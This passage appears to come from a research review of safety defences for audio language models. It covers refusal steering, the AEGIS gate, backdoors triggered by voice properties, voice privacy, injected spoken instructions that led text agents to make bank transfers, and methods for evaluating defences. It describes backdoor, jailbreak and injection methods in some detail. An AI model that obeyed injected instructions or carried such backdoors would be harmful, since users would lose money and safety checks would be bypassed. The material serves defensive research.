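Wang and colleagues computed a harmful-minus-harmless refusal vector for each kind of input. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech and text vectors were almost parallel (cosine 0.974) and almost equal in length. Adding the text vector at low strength raised refusals of harmful requests split between text and audio from 83.7% to 95.8%, while acceptance of harmless ones fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. Lin and colleagues had subtracted in the opposite order on the same model and made it less safe, so this result strengthens the case that their vector simply had the wrong sign.

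To combine the vectors $v_i$ from different kinds of input, Wang and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i (u^\top v_i)^2$. With a fixed push along $u$, a stronger setting makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Averaged over three combinations of inputs, the model refused 99.8% of harmful requests and accepted 46.2% of harmless ones at the strongest setting. At the weakest, it refused 92.4% of harmful requests and accepted 93.7% of harmless ones.

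OmniSteer therefore has a small network at each chosen layer that reads the activation $h$ and outputs a strength $\alpha$. If $q$ is the component of the steered activation along the shared direction, the training losses for the two kinds of request are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, \tau_+ - q) + \lambda_1|\alpha|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, \tau_- + q) + \lambda_2|\alpha|$$

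summed over layers. The first loss rewards pushing $q$ up to $\tau_+$, and the second rewards keeping it below $-\tau_-$. The $|\alpha|$ terms discourage steering that isn't needed.

OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2% across all inputs. The gain was smaller on speech, where the average over three models and two sets of spoken requests rose from 84.1% to 91.7%. Most of that gain came from three of the six comparisons. On one of the sets, Baichuan-Omni and MiniCPM-o refused slightly fewer harmful requests with OmniSteer than without it. Qwen2.5-Omni refused many more (96.7%, up from 81.7%), but it also accepted fewer harmless ones (76.0%, down from 86.0%).

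### Risk that the model represents but does not act on

Wang and colleagues also traced where in the model refusal fails. They projected each layer's activations onto the text refusal vector, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless typed request and 1 is the average harmful one. Harmful requests in a single form stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Harmful requests split between two forms reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "Mid-layer Dissolution".

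Before building AEGIS, Liao and colleagues asked whether audio jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to detect the harm or because it detects the harm but fails to refuse. They collected harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had drawn safe ones. At every layer, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the two groups. They measured each probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful recording higher than a random harmless one.

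They also estimated the tendency to refuse at each layer by converting the layer's activations into word probabilities and adding up the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless recordings became increasingly separable in the middle and late layers, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero throughout. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap.

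The two findings are compatible because a probe can still detect a weakened signal. For example, if the signal is 0.7 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, a probe can separate them perfectly, but a model that refuses only when the signal is above 0.8 would still answer every request.

A probe can also read a signal that doesn't affect refusal. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first reflects how dangerous the subject is, and later layers refuse only when the second exceeds 2. A probe can use the first number to distinguish a successful jailbreak at (3, 0.5) from a harmless request at (0, 0.5), but the model answers both because the second number is below 2 in each case. The model still needs the first number because it has to represent the subject of a question to answer it. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see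 whether the model's behaviour changes, as Arditi and colleagues did when they removed the refusal direction from text models.

The low probability of refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. Liao and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had succeeded, so refusal was bound to be unlikely in the final layers. They also averaged the probability over every word of the answer, although a refusal normally begins only once. If the probability were 1 at the first word and 0 afterwards, a 50-word answer would average just 0.02. The finding that the recordings remain separable is more informative, but the probe may partly detect unusual recordings rather than harm if the harmless examples were cleaner or simpler than the jailbreaks.

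### How AEGIS connects risk to refusal

AEGIS adds a route from the readable signal to refusal. The original model stays frozen. A small network, the gate, reads the activation $h_{\ell_g}$ at the last position of the request, in a middle layer that Liao and colleagues choose for each model from the probe results. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma\big(f_\theta(h_{\ell_g})\big)$$

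where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into that range. In a set of later layers, LoRA adapters then change the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activation $h$ to a few numbers, $B$ expands them back to full size, and $\alpha$ scales the result. The correction $B(A(h))$ depends on the activation, unlike a fixed steering vector.

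In the two-number example, let the correction be (0, 2) and $\alpha$ be 1. If the gate gives the jailbreak a score of 0.95, its activation moves from (3, 0.5) to (3, 2.4), and the model refuses. A harmless request with a score of 0.05 would move only from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.6). In use, AEGIS runs the adapters only if $g$ passes a threshold, then raises $\alpha$ until the output meets a set criterion for refusal. For a jailbreak with a score of 0.6, the second number would reach only 1.7 at first, but it would reach 2.3 with $\alpha = 1.5$.

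This makes AEGIS behave much like a guard model that reads the main model's activations. Once the gate flags a request, the adapters push the model until it refuses, so if the gate wrongly flags a harmless user's request, the model will probably refuse it.

Liao and colleagues train the gate and the adapters together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \text{BCE}(g, z) + 0.01\,g$$

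The first term trains the model to write the desired answer. The second, binary cross-entropy, compares the gate's score $g$ with the correct label $z$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. For a harmful request, this term is 0.11 when $g = 0.9$ and 2.30 when $g = 0.1$. The last term slightly discourages the gate from opening unnecessarily.

### What AEGIS achieves

The tests covered six models and three benchmarks: AJailBench, two subsets of JALMBench, and the multi-speaker dialogues from the SALMONN-Guard study. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, this rate fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the benchmark under test, and to 2.6% when training excluded that benchmark.

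The table averages the three benchmarks for four of the models. Refusals of harmless requests come from a spoken version of XSTest.

| Model | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, benchmark in training | Unsafe, benchmark left out | Harmless refused, no defence | Benchmark in training | Benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 23.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
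| Ultravox v0.5 | 4.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 26.8% | 34.3% | 28.1% |
| Voxtral Small | 22.7% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 10.9% | 12.8% |

Voxtral Small accounts for about half of the 2.6% average. When the tested benchmark was left out of training, Voxtral Small's unsafe rate fell only from 18.9% to 10.3% on AJailBench and from 22.8% to 13.2% on JALMBench. A gate trained on known attacks may therefore not protect every model equally well against new ones.

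Over-refusal rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models, or 6.9 when the tested benchmark was left out. Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal, but the undefended models refused 16.9% of the harmless requests on average, so 6.3 points is a relative increase of more than a third. Gemma's rate nearly doubled and Voxtral's more than tripled.

In an experiment on Qwen2-Audio, removing the gate made the adapters act on every request. This protected the model about as well, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 with the gate. Putting adapters in all layers raised these refusals by 22.1 points.

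The results on multi-speaker dialogues leave it unclear what the gate has learned. Phi-4's unsafe rate on them fell from 46.4% to zero when training contained no such dialogues, and to 1.3% when it did. The gate may have learned a general sign of harm, or it may have learned to flag anything unlike its harmless training examples, which were synthetic readings of single prompts. XSTest can't show which, because it also consists of single questions in synthetic speech. Harmless dialogues, noisy recordings and foreign-language requests would test this better. Liao and colleagues also don't report how AEGIS affects ordinary tasks such as transcription, or how much time the repeated increases in $\alpha$ take.

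Like the steering methods, AEGIS needs access to the model's internals, and users of an open model can remove it. An attacker with white-box access could also optimise a recording to keep the gate's score below the threshold, so the adapters would never run. Training the gate on recordings optimised against it, much as Alexos and colleagues trained their models, could make this harder.

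## Backdoors, privacy leakage and instructions hidden in background sound

AEGIS and the other defences described so far are designed to make a model refuse harmful requests, but some threats fall outside this approach. A backdoored model can refuse harmful requests throughout testing, then answer them once it receives a particular kind of sound. A model can infer a speaker's age or health while answering an ordinary question. A voice assistant can carry out an instruction that would be harmless from its owner but comes from a nearby loudspeaker. There is less evidence on protection against these threats than against jailbreaks, which Luo and colleagues found to be the focus of most defence research.

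### Models that stop refusing on cue

An attacker plants a backdoor by altering some of the training data, or the model's weights, so that the model links a trigger to behaviour the attacker has chosen. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) altered a few per cent of the training recordings for MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni to try to make each model refuse harmful requests unless the recording had a chosen property, such as an emotional voice. The table averages the three models' results on AudioSafe, their collection of 2,000 requests covering nine kinds of risk. The last two columns show the results under two general-purpose defences.

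| Trigger | Harmful requests refused, no trigger | Attack success with trigger | After speech detection | After mixing with a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 99.3% | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 99.3% | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 98.9% | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 89.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

A developer who tested the first three kinds of model with ordinary recordings would see almost perfect refusal. The training loss, which developers watch for signs of trouble, also changed little.

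The accent results are weaker than they look because the accent itself made little difference. On AdvBench, models trained with an accent trigger failed to refuse about 45% of harmful requests when the accent was absent and answered 53% when it was present. The altered training data had damaged refusal in general.

### Backdoors inside reused components

Developers reuse public encoders and language models, and a downloaded component can contain a backdoor. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, studied this in a small speech model with the usual encoder, projector and language model. They used a short click to trigger a false transcription or a false judgement of the speaker's emotion, gender or age. When they trained the whole model on poisoned data, the click produced the false output for 93.7% to 99.2% of recordings, depending on the task.

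The researchers then reused one part of the backdoored model (the encoder, projector or language model) and trained the other two on clean data, as a developer might with a public encoder. The false transcription never appeared, whichever part they reused. The false emotion appeared for 63.5% of recordings with the backdoored encoder, 19.1% with the projector and 17.2% with the language model. Some of these are probably ordinary mistakes, because the three models identified emotions correctly only 53% to 69% of the time and would sometimes have reported anger without any click.

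Fortier and colleagues suggest that retraining on clean data removes a backdoor when the data contradict the planted output. This would make a planted emotion label harder to remove than a planted transcription, since a sentence has one correct transcription but the same voice can plausibly sound angry or afraid. If this is right, retraining should work best against backdoors whose output is plainly wrong.

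Even when the encoder had never received poisoned data, the backdoor still worked for 91.0% of recordings in both the transcription and emotion tasks, because the other parts of the model learned it.

### Checking where data and models came from

Provenance records are a sensible first protection. A developer notes where each recording and component came from, and checks a cryptographic fingerprint of every downloaded file. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can look up which models were built with it.

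A valid fingerprint proves only that the file is the one its publisher released, not that the publisher trained on clean data. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that the model's provider or an insider could carry out, and their files would pass this check.

Their trigger is also unusually hard to filter because it is one person's natural voice. The attacker needs recordings of that person for training but never has to send any sound to the finished model. For their main target, the backdoor worked on 92.4% of unseen recordings with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. But the model also produced the planted phrase for 19.5% of the recordings in one collection of ordinary speech, which a developer who ran that test would notice.

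### Removing a backdoor from the weights

Krčo and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the compromised models further on clean speech. They tested this on Whisper, which only transcribes, and on the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The table gives the share of the target's recordings that still triggered the backdoor.

| Model and target | Before | Clean speech from a different collection | Same collection, without the target | Same collection, with the target |
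|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, speaker A | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, speaker B | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, speaker A | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, speaker B | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Almost any further training removed the backdoor from Whisper. For the audio language model, only training on clean recordings of the target speaker removed it for both speakers, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't know whose voice to include. The comparison covers only two speakers, but it gives reason not to assume that repairs proven on speech recognisers will work on audio language models.

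Lin, Yu and colleagues tried a different repair called Fine-Mixing, which combines the compromised model's weights with those of a clean model. It eliminated the emotion and noise backdoors in Qwen2-Audio. In MiniCPM-o, however, the noise trigger still worked 92.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers and refused at most 22% of harmful requests without a trigger. Even the good results are hard to interpret, because a repaired model that refused every request would score perfectly on both of the study's measures.

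Another option is unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing the planted behaviour. *GhostWord* (2026), a study of backdoors in speech recognition, found that unlearning reduced attack success to nearly zero after five or six passes through a small clean dataset. Transcription errors rose as the training continued, so a defender has to stop soon after the backdoor disappears. That is difficult if the defender doesn't know the trigger, because they can't test whether it still works.

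### Finding poisoned data and triggers

A developer with the training data can look for the poisoned recordings before repairing anything. Activation clustering sorts recordings with the same label into two groups, on the assumption that poisoned and clean ones produce different activations. When Fortier and colleagues tried this, it failed for all four tasks, mostly because the recordings separated by the speaker's gender instead. Sorting them into four groups did isolate the poisoned recordings, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, which a real defender couldn't do without already knowing which recordings were poisoned. Some of the other groups were also misleading. In one, 84% of the recordings were of people saying the same sentence, and deleting that group would have removed mostly good data.

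Other methods look for the trigger when a recording arrives. Voice activity detection keeps the parts of a recording that contain speech and removes the rest. As the first table shows, it stopped almost all the attacks that used background noise. It did little against triggers based on speaking rate or emotion, which are properties of the speech itself. On MiniCPM-o and Qwen2.5-Omni, those triggers still worked at least 95% of the time. *GhostWord* also found that the detector removed trigger sounds added during silence but not those added during speech.

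*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects triggers from a model's outputs alone. Suppose a backdoored command recogniser labels a recording of "stop" as "go" because it contains a trigger. STEP mixes in other sounds until the word is unintelligible. This should change an ordinary recording's label, but the trigger may keep the label of this recording at "go". STEP also applies mild distortions that leave the word clear. An ordinary recording should keep its label, but the distortions may damage the trigger and turn "go" back into "stop". The detector learns how stable the labels of ordinary recordings are under both treatments and flags recordings that don't fit the pattern.

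Across seven attacks, the STEP detector had an average AUROC of 97.92%. At the threshold where it missed triggers and raised false alarms equally often, both error rates averaged 4.54%. If only one of 10,000 recordings contained a trigger, the detector would flag about 454 harmless ones at that threshold. It would therefore be more useful for auditing a suspicious model than for blocking live requests.

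Wang and colleagues evaluated STEP on audio classifiers. Using it on an audio language model would require a way to decide when two free-form answers count as the same. A developer could reduce each answer to "refused" or "complied", which might expose a backdoor that switches off refusal but would miss one that changes a word in a transcript.

Work on speech recognisers is also growing. *SpeechGuard* (2026), unrelated to the 2024 jailbreak defence of the same name, proposes an online backdoor defence for them and describes a gap in such protections. For audio language models, the defences with test results above are mostly general methods applied to a new kind of model, and none worked reliably across triggers and models.

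### What a voice reveals

Luo and colleagues report that, according to the HearSay benchmark, audio language models can reveal a speaker's gender, age, health and identity from the sound of the voice alone. Another study they cite used faint background sounds to determine, with high precision, where recordings were made. SH-Bench, a bystander privacy benchmark, indicates that models may fail to separate the user from people talking nearby, and so transcribe and analyse those people's conversations without their consent.

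Baseline results from Fortier and colleagues suggest how precise such inferences can be. Before they added any backdoor, their small model correctly identified speakers' gender in 98.1% of recordings in one collection and estimated age with an average error of 5.2 years. Because they had trained it for these tasks, the figures are better evidence of how much information a voice contains than of what a general assistant would reveal without being asked.

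Training a model to refuse to guess a speaker's age or diagnosis gives limited protection, because the model may still use that information when answering a different question. In the clinical study mentioned earlier, apparent age affected the models' decisions even though nobody had asked about it. Preventing this requires removing the information before it reaches the backbone.

### Anonymising the voice

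Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that nobody can match it to the original speaker. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but leaves its rhythm, pace and intonation unchanged. A more drastic method, ASR-BN, extracts the spoken content and generates a new recording in a different voice. The organisers of the Voice Privacy Challenge, a competition in this field, provide implementations of both.

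Krčo and colleagues tested these methods as defences against their speaker-activated backdoor, which also roughly measures how much of a speaker's identity remains. The backdoor still worked on 3.4% to 12.9% of the target's recordings after the McAdams method, and on at most 0.6% after ASR-BN.

An attacker who included anonymised recordings in the poisoned training data largely restored the backdoor, with success rates of 74.0% to 99.1% for McAdams and 52.6% to 90.5% for ASR-BN. The ASR-BN result is odd if the new voice contains no trace of the old one. Either some of the speaker's identity leaks through, or the generated voice itself triggers the backdoor and would do so for anyone who used the anonymiser. The reported rates cover only the target speakers, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for privacy because only the first explanation means that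 the anonymiser failed to hide the speaker.

Luo and colleagues propose separating identity from content inside the model instead. One common way to attempt this is to train the encoder against a second network that tries to recognise the speaker. The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the useful task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$ is the second network's error and $\lambda$ sets the importance of privacy. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.1$ and that a change to the encoder raises the task error from 0.50 to 0.55 and the recognition error from 0.1 to 1.0. The total falls from 0.49 to 0.45, so training accepts a small loss of comprehension in exchange for much better concealment. The weakness is that a stronger recogniser, trained later on the finished encoder's output, may still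 succeed where the first one failed.

Separation inside the model also leaves the original recording with whoever runs the model. Anonymising the recording on the user's device avoids this, but the words can still identify the speaker and background sounds can reveal the location.

Researchers have begun working on building privacy into the model. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Kuzmin and colleagues on privacy-preserving models for live spoken dialogue.

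### Tasks that need the voice

Removing the speaker's identity from audio interferes with several uses. AudioGuard has to detect a child's voice, and voice login has to recognise the speaker. A model that responds to distress needs the speaker's tone, which ASR-BN may flatten. McAdams mostly preserves tone but leaks more about the speaker.

One compromise is to extract only what a task needs. A detector on the user's device could send a single label, such as "probably a child", with the anonymised speech. The main model would then receive an age group but no voiceprint. The operator would depend on the detector being right, because the main model could not check the label against the original sound.

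Bystanders need different treatment, because anonymising their voices leaves their words intact. A device could isolate the user's speech and discard the rest before sending anything. That would suit someone dictating a message on a train, but the assistant could not usefully summarise a meeting.

### Instructions from someone other than the user

Sound from a video, a voicemail or a person across the room can contain instructions. A chatbot that obeys them might give a worse answer, but an assistant that can send messages or move money can cause direct harm. Refusal is a poor safeguard because the requested action is often legitimate. For example, a request to pay a bill is fine if it comes from the account holder but fraudulent if it comes from a radio advertisement.

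Feng and colleagues' survey describes several studies of this kind of risk. Hou and colleagues (2025) tested context injection and judgment hijacking, which the survey classes as attacks that state their instructions openly in speech. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) found that malicious instructions inserted partway through an otherwise harmless conversation could get past the initial safety filters, so screening only the opening is not enough. Jain and colleagues' VoiceAgentBench covers voice assistants with tools, where a successful jailbreak can trigger unauthorised system commands. Chen, Song and colleagues' loudspeaker tests, described earlier, show that an attack sound can work after travelling through a real room.

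Krčo and colleagues give the most detailed figures on what happens next, although their instruction came from a backdoor in the speech model, not from background sound. Their compromised version of Whisper was designed to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript whenever the target spoke, and it did so for 93.2% of the target's recordings. Ordinary text agents with access to a simulated bank then received the altered transcripts and made the transfer between 47.9% of the time (Claude Haiku) and 82.3% of the time (Claude Opus). Multiplying the rates suggests that up to about 77% of the target's utterances would have led to a transfer.

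The agents had little basis for rejecting the instruction, because it arrived as part of the user's own message. The same problem arises with background speech when an assistant merges all incoming sound into one transcript. Labelling each sentence by speaker would help, but it requires the voice information that anonymisation removes. It also would not stop the backdoor, which adds the instruction to the user's own words.

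### Limiting what the assistant can do

Permission limits reduce the damage an attack can do, even if the model does not recognise it. Software outside the model decides which tools the model may use and with what arguments. A recipe-reading assistant needs no access to a bank account. A bill-paying assistant might be able to pay only saved recipients, up to a daily total, so that an attacker cannot get around the limit by splitting a large payment into many small ones.

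A confirmation step asks the user to approve an action before the software carries it out. If an injected instruction reaches the payment tool with probability $p$, the user mistakenly approves it with probability $q$, and the limit is $c$, then the expected loss per attempt is at most

$$p \times q \times c$$

With $p = 0.77$, no confirmation ($q = 1$) and a $5,000 transfer, the expected loss is $3,850. If users wrongly approved one request in ten and transfers were limited to $100, it would be $7.70. The one-in-ten error rate is invented, and it would probably rise if the assistant asked for approval so often that people stopped reading the requests. Confirmation is therefore best kept for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

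The approval also has to come through a channel the attacker can't reach. If the assistant asks aloud whether to proceed, the loudspeaker that played the instruction can also play a "yes". Requiring a tap on a phone screen avoids this. The screen should show the recipient and amount taken directly from the pending payment, because a compromised model could describe the payment falsely.

A stricter rule would disable the sensitive tools whenever the assistant processes sound from an untrusted source, and restore them only after the user gives a new instruction. This would stop a voicemail from starting a payment. It would also prevent the assistant from paying a plumber who left bank details in a voicemail, even at the user's request, unless the software lets the user approve that payment separately.

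## Testing whether a defence works

The most direct comparison of defences for audio language models is in the September 2026 paper that introduced AEGIS. Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS and six other defences on Qwen2-Audio, using the same recordings and judge for each. AJailBench supplied 1,490 recordings. JALMBench supplied 700 harmful requests in varied voices and languages, and 246 that split the harmful content between sound and typed text. SACRED-Bench, from the SALMONN-Guard study, supplied 1,364 dialogues between several speakers.

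The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. The last column shows the change in refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless refused (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 0 |
| RRS | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21% | 17.02% | 42.96% | +0.8 |
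| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 |
| Transcription first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 |
| Safety prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 |
| AEGIS, tested benchmark left out of training | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 |

Only SARSteer and AEGIS lowered the unsafe rate by a useful amount on all three benchmarks, but SARSteer also made Qwen2-Audio refuse most harmless questions. Its refusal rate on those questions rose by 41.6 points, from 36.8% to 78.4%.

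ALMGuard did no better than having no defence. On AJailBench, there were eight more unsafe answers out of 1,490 with ALMGuard than without it, which could easily be chance, but on JALMBench there were 57 more out of 946, which is too many to be chance.

Transcribing the recording first nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the dialogues but almost doubled them on JALMBench. Liao and colleagues don't explain this. A transcript may make a harmful dialogue explicit, so the model refuses it, but it may also make a split or heavily accented request easier to understand, so the model gives a more useful answer.

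### Why the results differ from the original papers

Three of the defences did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. The table below lists each method's originally reported result and its average over the three benchmarks, where the undefended model averaged 23.9%.

| Method | Test in its own paper | Before | After | Average in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRS | Plain harmful questions, Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% | 5.9% | 25.5% |
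| ALMGuard | Six attacks, four models | 41.6% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| OmniSteer | Harmful spoken requests not refused, three other models | 15.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| SARSteer | AJailBench, Qwen2-Audio, five random seeds | 46.9% | 17.3% | 12.5% |

Yang and colleagues designed RRS for plain harmful questions, so its failure on jailbreaks doesn't contradict their results. ALMGuard works best against optimised sound, but most of the recordings in the comparison rely on wording, voices or several speakers.

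Liao and colleagues retrained RRS, OmniSteer, ALMGuard and SARSteer on the data they used for AEGIS, which may also have weakened these competing methods. Retraining gave every method the same information, but RRS and SARSteer rely on harmless near-copies of harmful requests. Without these near-copies, both could be expected to refuse more harmless requests, as they did here. OmniSteer's results are so close to the undefended model's that the retrained version may hardly have intervened. Liao and colleagues do not report their settings for the other methods, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether better tuning would have helped.

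Lin and colleagues had a similar experience with RRS, which they retrained on 100 samples instead of the 1,400 recordings used in the original study and compared with SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio. RRS left attack success almost unchanged on their main test (52.4%, compared with 51.6% undefended) and raised it from 27.5% to 38.4% on another. Lin and colleagues attribute these results mostly to the shortage of training data. The results are useful to a developer who has only 100 examples, but they are a poor guide to how well RRS works with more.

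The judges differed as well, and the effect is easiest to see with AJailBench. Lin and colleagues found that undefended Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 46.9% of its recordings, while Liao and colleagues found 12.55% for the same model. Lin and colleagues used a judge based on Mistral-7B and sampled 200 recordings. Chance variation from sampling could not plausibly produce such a large gap, so the judge, the accompanying text or the choice of recordings must account for most of it.

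Even so, SARSteer removed a similar share of the unsafe answers in both studies, 63% in one and 65% in the other. The measured benefit of a defence can therefore be similar under different judges even when the rates of unsafe answers differ.

SARSteer did not cause as much over-refusal in Lin and colleagues' test. Their balanced refusal rate of 80.0% for SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio means the model refused at most about 40% of their harmless near-copies, compared with 78.4% on XSTest. Both teams counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Lin and colleagues' list includes "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer about how to avoid burning onions would count as a refusal. Cautious wording may explain some of the difference between the two rates, but probably not all of it.

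Finally, researchers tend to test their own method more carefully than its competitors. SARSteer beats RRS in the SARSteer paper, but loses to AEGIS in the AEGIS paper. Liao and colleagues chose which layer AEGIS reads for each model, and a competitor tuned less carefully would be at a disadvantage even if everyone acted in good faith. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their ten-model comparison because they did not propose a defence of their own, but they tested only VoiceShield and a safety prompt.

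AEGIS's lead is too large for these reasons to explain fully. However, it comes from one team's tests on one model, and AEGIS left more unsafe answers on some other models, such as Voxtral Small. An independent test could well find a smaller lead.

### Attacks designed for the defence

All the recordings in the comparison came from existing benchmarks, so none was designed to get past AEGIS. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. Research on text models has repeatedly shown that a defence can stop existing attacks and still fail against one built to evade it.

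Lin and colleagues report tests of SARSteer that they call adaptive. They used two attacks designed for text models, PAIR and GCG, and converted the resulting text to speech. PAIR rewords the request, and GCG adds an optimised string of text to it. They tried each attack on 50 requests to Kimi-Audio. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported rates.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SARSteer |
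|---|---|---|
| PAIR, spoken | 58% (44% to 71%) | 10% (4% to 21%) |
| GCG, spoken | 14% (7% to 26%) | 6% (2% to 16%) |

The PAIR result is encouraging, because SARSteer stopped most of an attack that worked well on the undefended model. But Lin and colleagues do not say that either attack used knowledge of SARSteer, or that they searched for wording that worked while the steering was active. Both are better described as transferred attacks. They show that SARSteer can resist jailbreaks unlike the plain requests it was built from, but not how well it holds up when an attacker prepares for it.

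GCG is also too weak to be a useful test here. Kimi-Audio gave unsafe answers to 15.6% of plain requests in the main experiment, and GCG's optimised text did not raise that rate. Lin and colleagues suggest that converting the text to speech distorts it.

The tests of SARSteer against altered sound on Qwen2-Audio have the same weakness. SARSteer lowered the attack success rate from 24.4% to 6.0% for optimised changes to the waveform and from 27.2% to 7.2% for random noise. But plain recordings of the same requests succeeded 51.6% of the time on the undefended model, so both alterations made that model safer, probably by making the speech harder to understand. Before researchers credit a defence with stopping an attack, they should check that the attack succeeds more often than a plain recording of the same request.

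A true adaptive test would attack the defended system as a whole. For SARSteer, the attacker would know the method and search against the steered model. For AEGIS, the attacker would also try to keep the risk score low. The closest example for audio is the test of ALMGuard described earlier, in which AdvWave's success rate on LLaMA-Omni rose from 2.9% to about two-thirds once the attacker accounted for the added signal. SARSteer and AEGIS might do better, but their reported results don't show whether they would.

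A test also needs to account for how many attempts an attacker can make. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter the models' answers. The filter reduced unsafe answers to direct requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. But when the attacker could try 40 persuasive rewordings, it reduced attack success only from 90.4% to 82.1%.

The 11.3% average improvement discussed earlier matches the mean of the three smallest reductions in the full results (13.2, 10.6 and 10.0 percentage points). The mean of all five reductions is 14.3 points.

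A defence that can't stop repeated attempts may still increase the number an attacker needs. Azure's content filter raised the average number of edited recordings needed for a success from 57.7 to 118.1. Averages like this can mislead because they include only the requests for which the attack eventually worked. If a defence blocks all the difficult requests, the remaining successes may be the easy ones, and the average can fall. This may be why one safety prompt appeared to make AdvWave slightly quicker, with 3.9 rounds per success compared with 4.3 without a defence. The success rate after a fixed number of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, is a clearer measure.

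### What fifty samples can show

The confidence intervals in the SARSteer table use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of requests, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

PAIR succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts against SARSteer, so the defence's true failure rate against PAIR could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The fall from 58% is still far too large to be due to chance.

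The GCG result is different. A fall from 14% to 6% means 7 successes without SARSteer and 3 with it. Suppose that Lin and colleagues used the same 50 requests both times, and make the most favourable assumption, which is that SARSteer stopped four attacks and did not cause any new failures. If it really had no effect, each of those four changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all four went in the same direction would be

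$$2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$$

Chance alone would produce results this one-sided one time in eight. A study with separate samples would need about 220 requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 14% to 6%.

Repeating a test with different random seeds can reveal some of this variation. Over five seeds, the attack success rate against SARSteer on AJailBench ranged from 15% to 20%. A single run at 17% would therefore not show that a competing defence was better or worse.

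Small samples are a particular problem when researchers divide their results by model. Feng and colleagues used 100 harmful requests per model. With the safety prompt, the success rate for harmful requests placed among harmless ones fell on average across the ten models, but rose from 39% to 50% on Voxtral-Small. The rise could be chance, or the prompt could make that model less safe in that situation. A developer planning to use Voxtral-Small would need a larger test to find out.

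### Checking the judge

More requests do not help if the judge is wrong in a consistent way. The human check of SARSteer's results, mentioned earlier, gives the judge's error rates. It caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers (98.4%) but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%). If $p$ is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge should report

$$m = 0.984\,p + 0.137\,(1-p)$$

For undefended Qwen2-Audio, the reported rate $m$ was 51.6%, which would make the true rate about 45%. For the steered model, the reported rate was 10.8%, which is lower than the judge's false alarm rate of 13.7%, so the formula would give a negative true rate. The judge's false alarm rate must therefore differ between models or defences, and a single correction can't be right for all of them.

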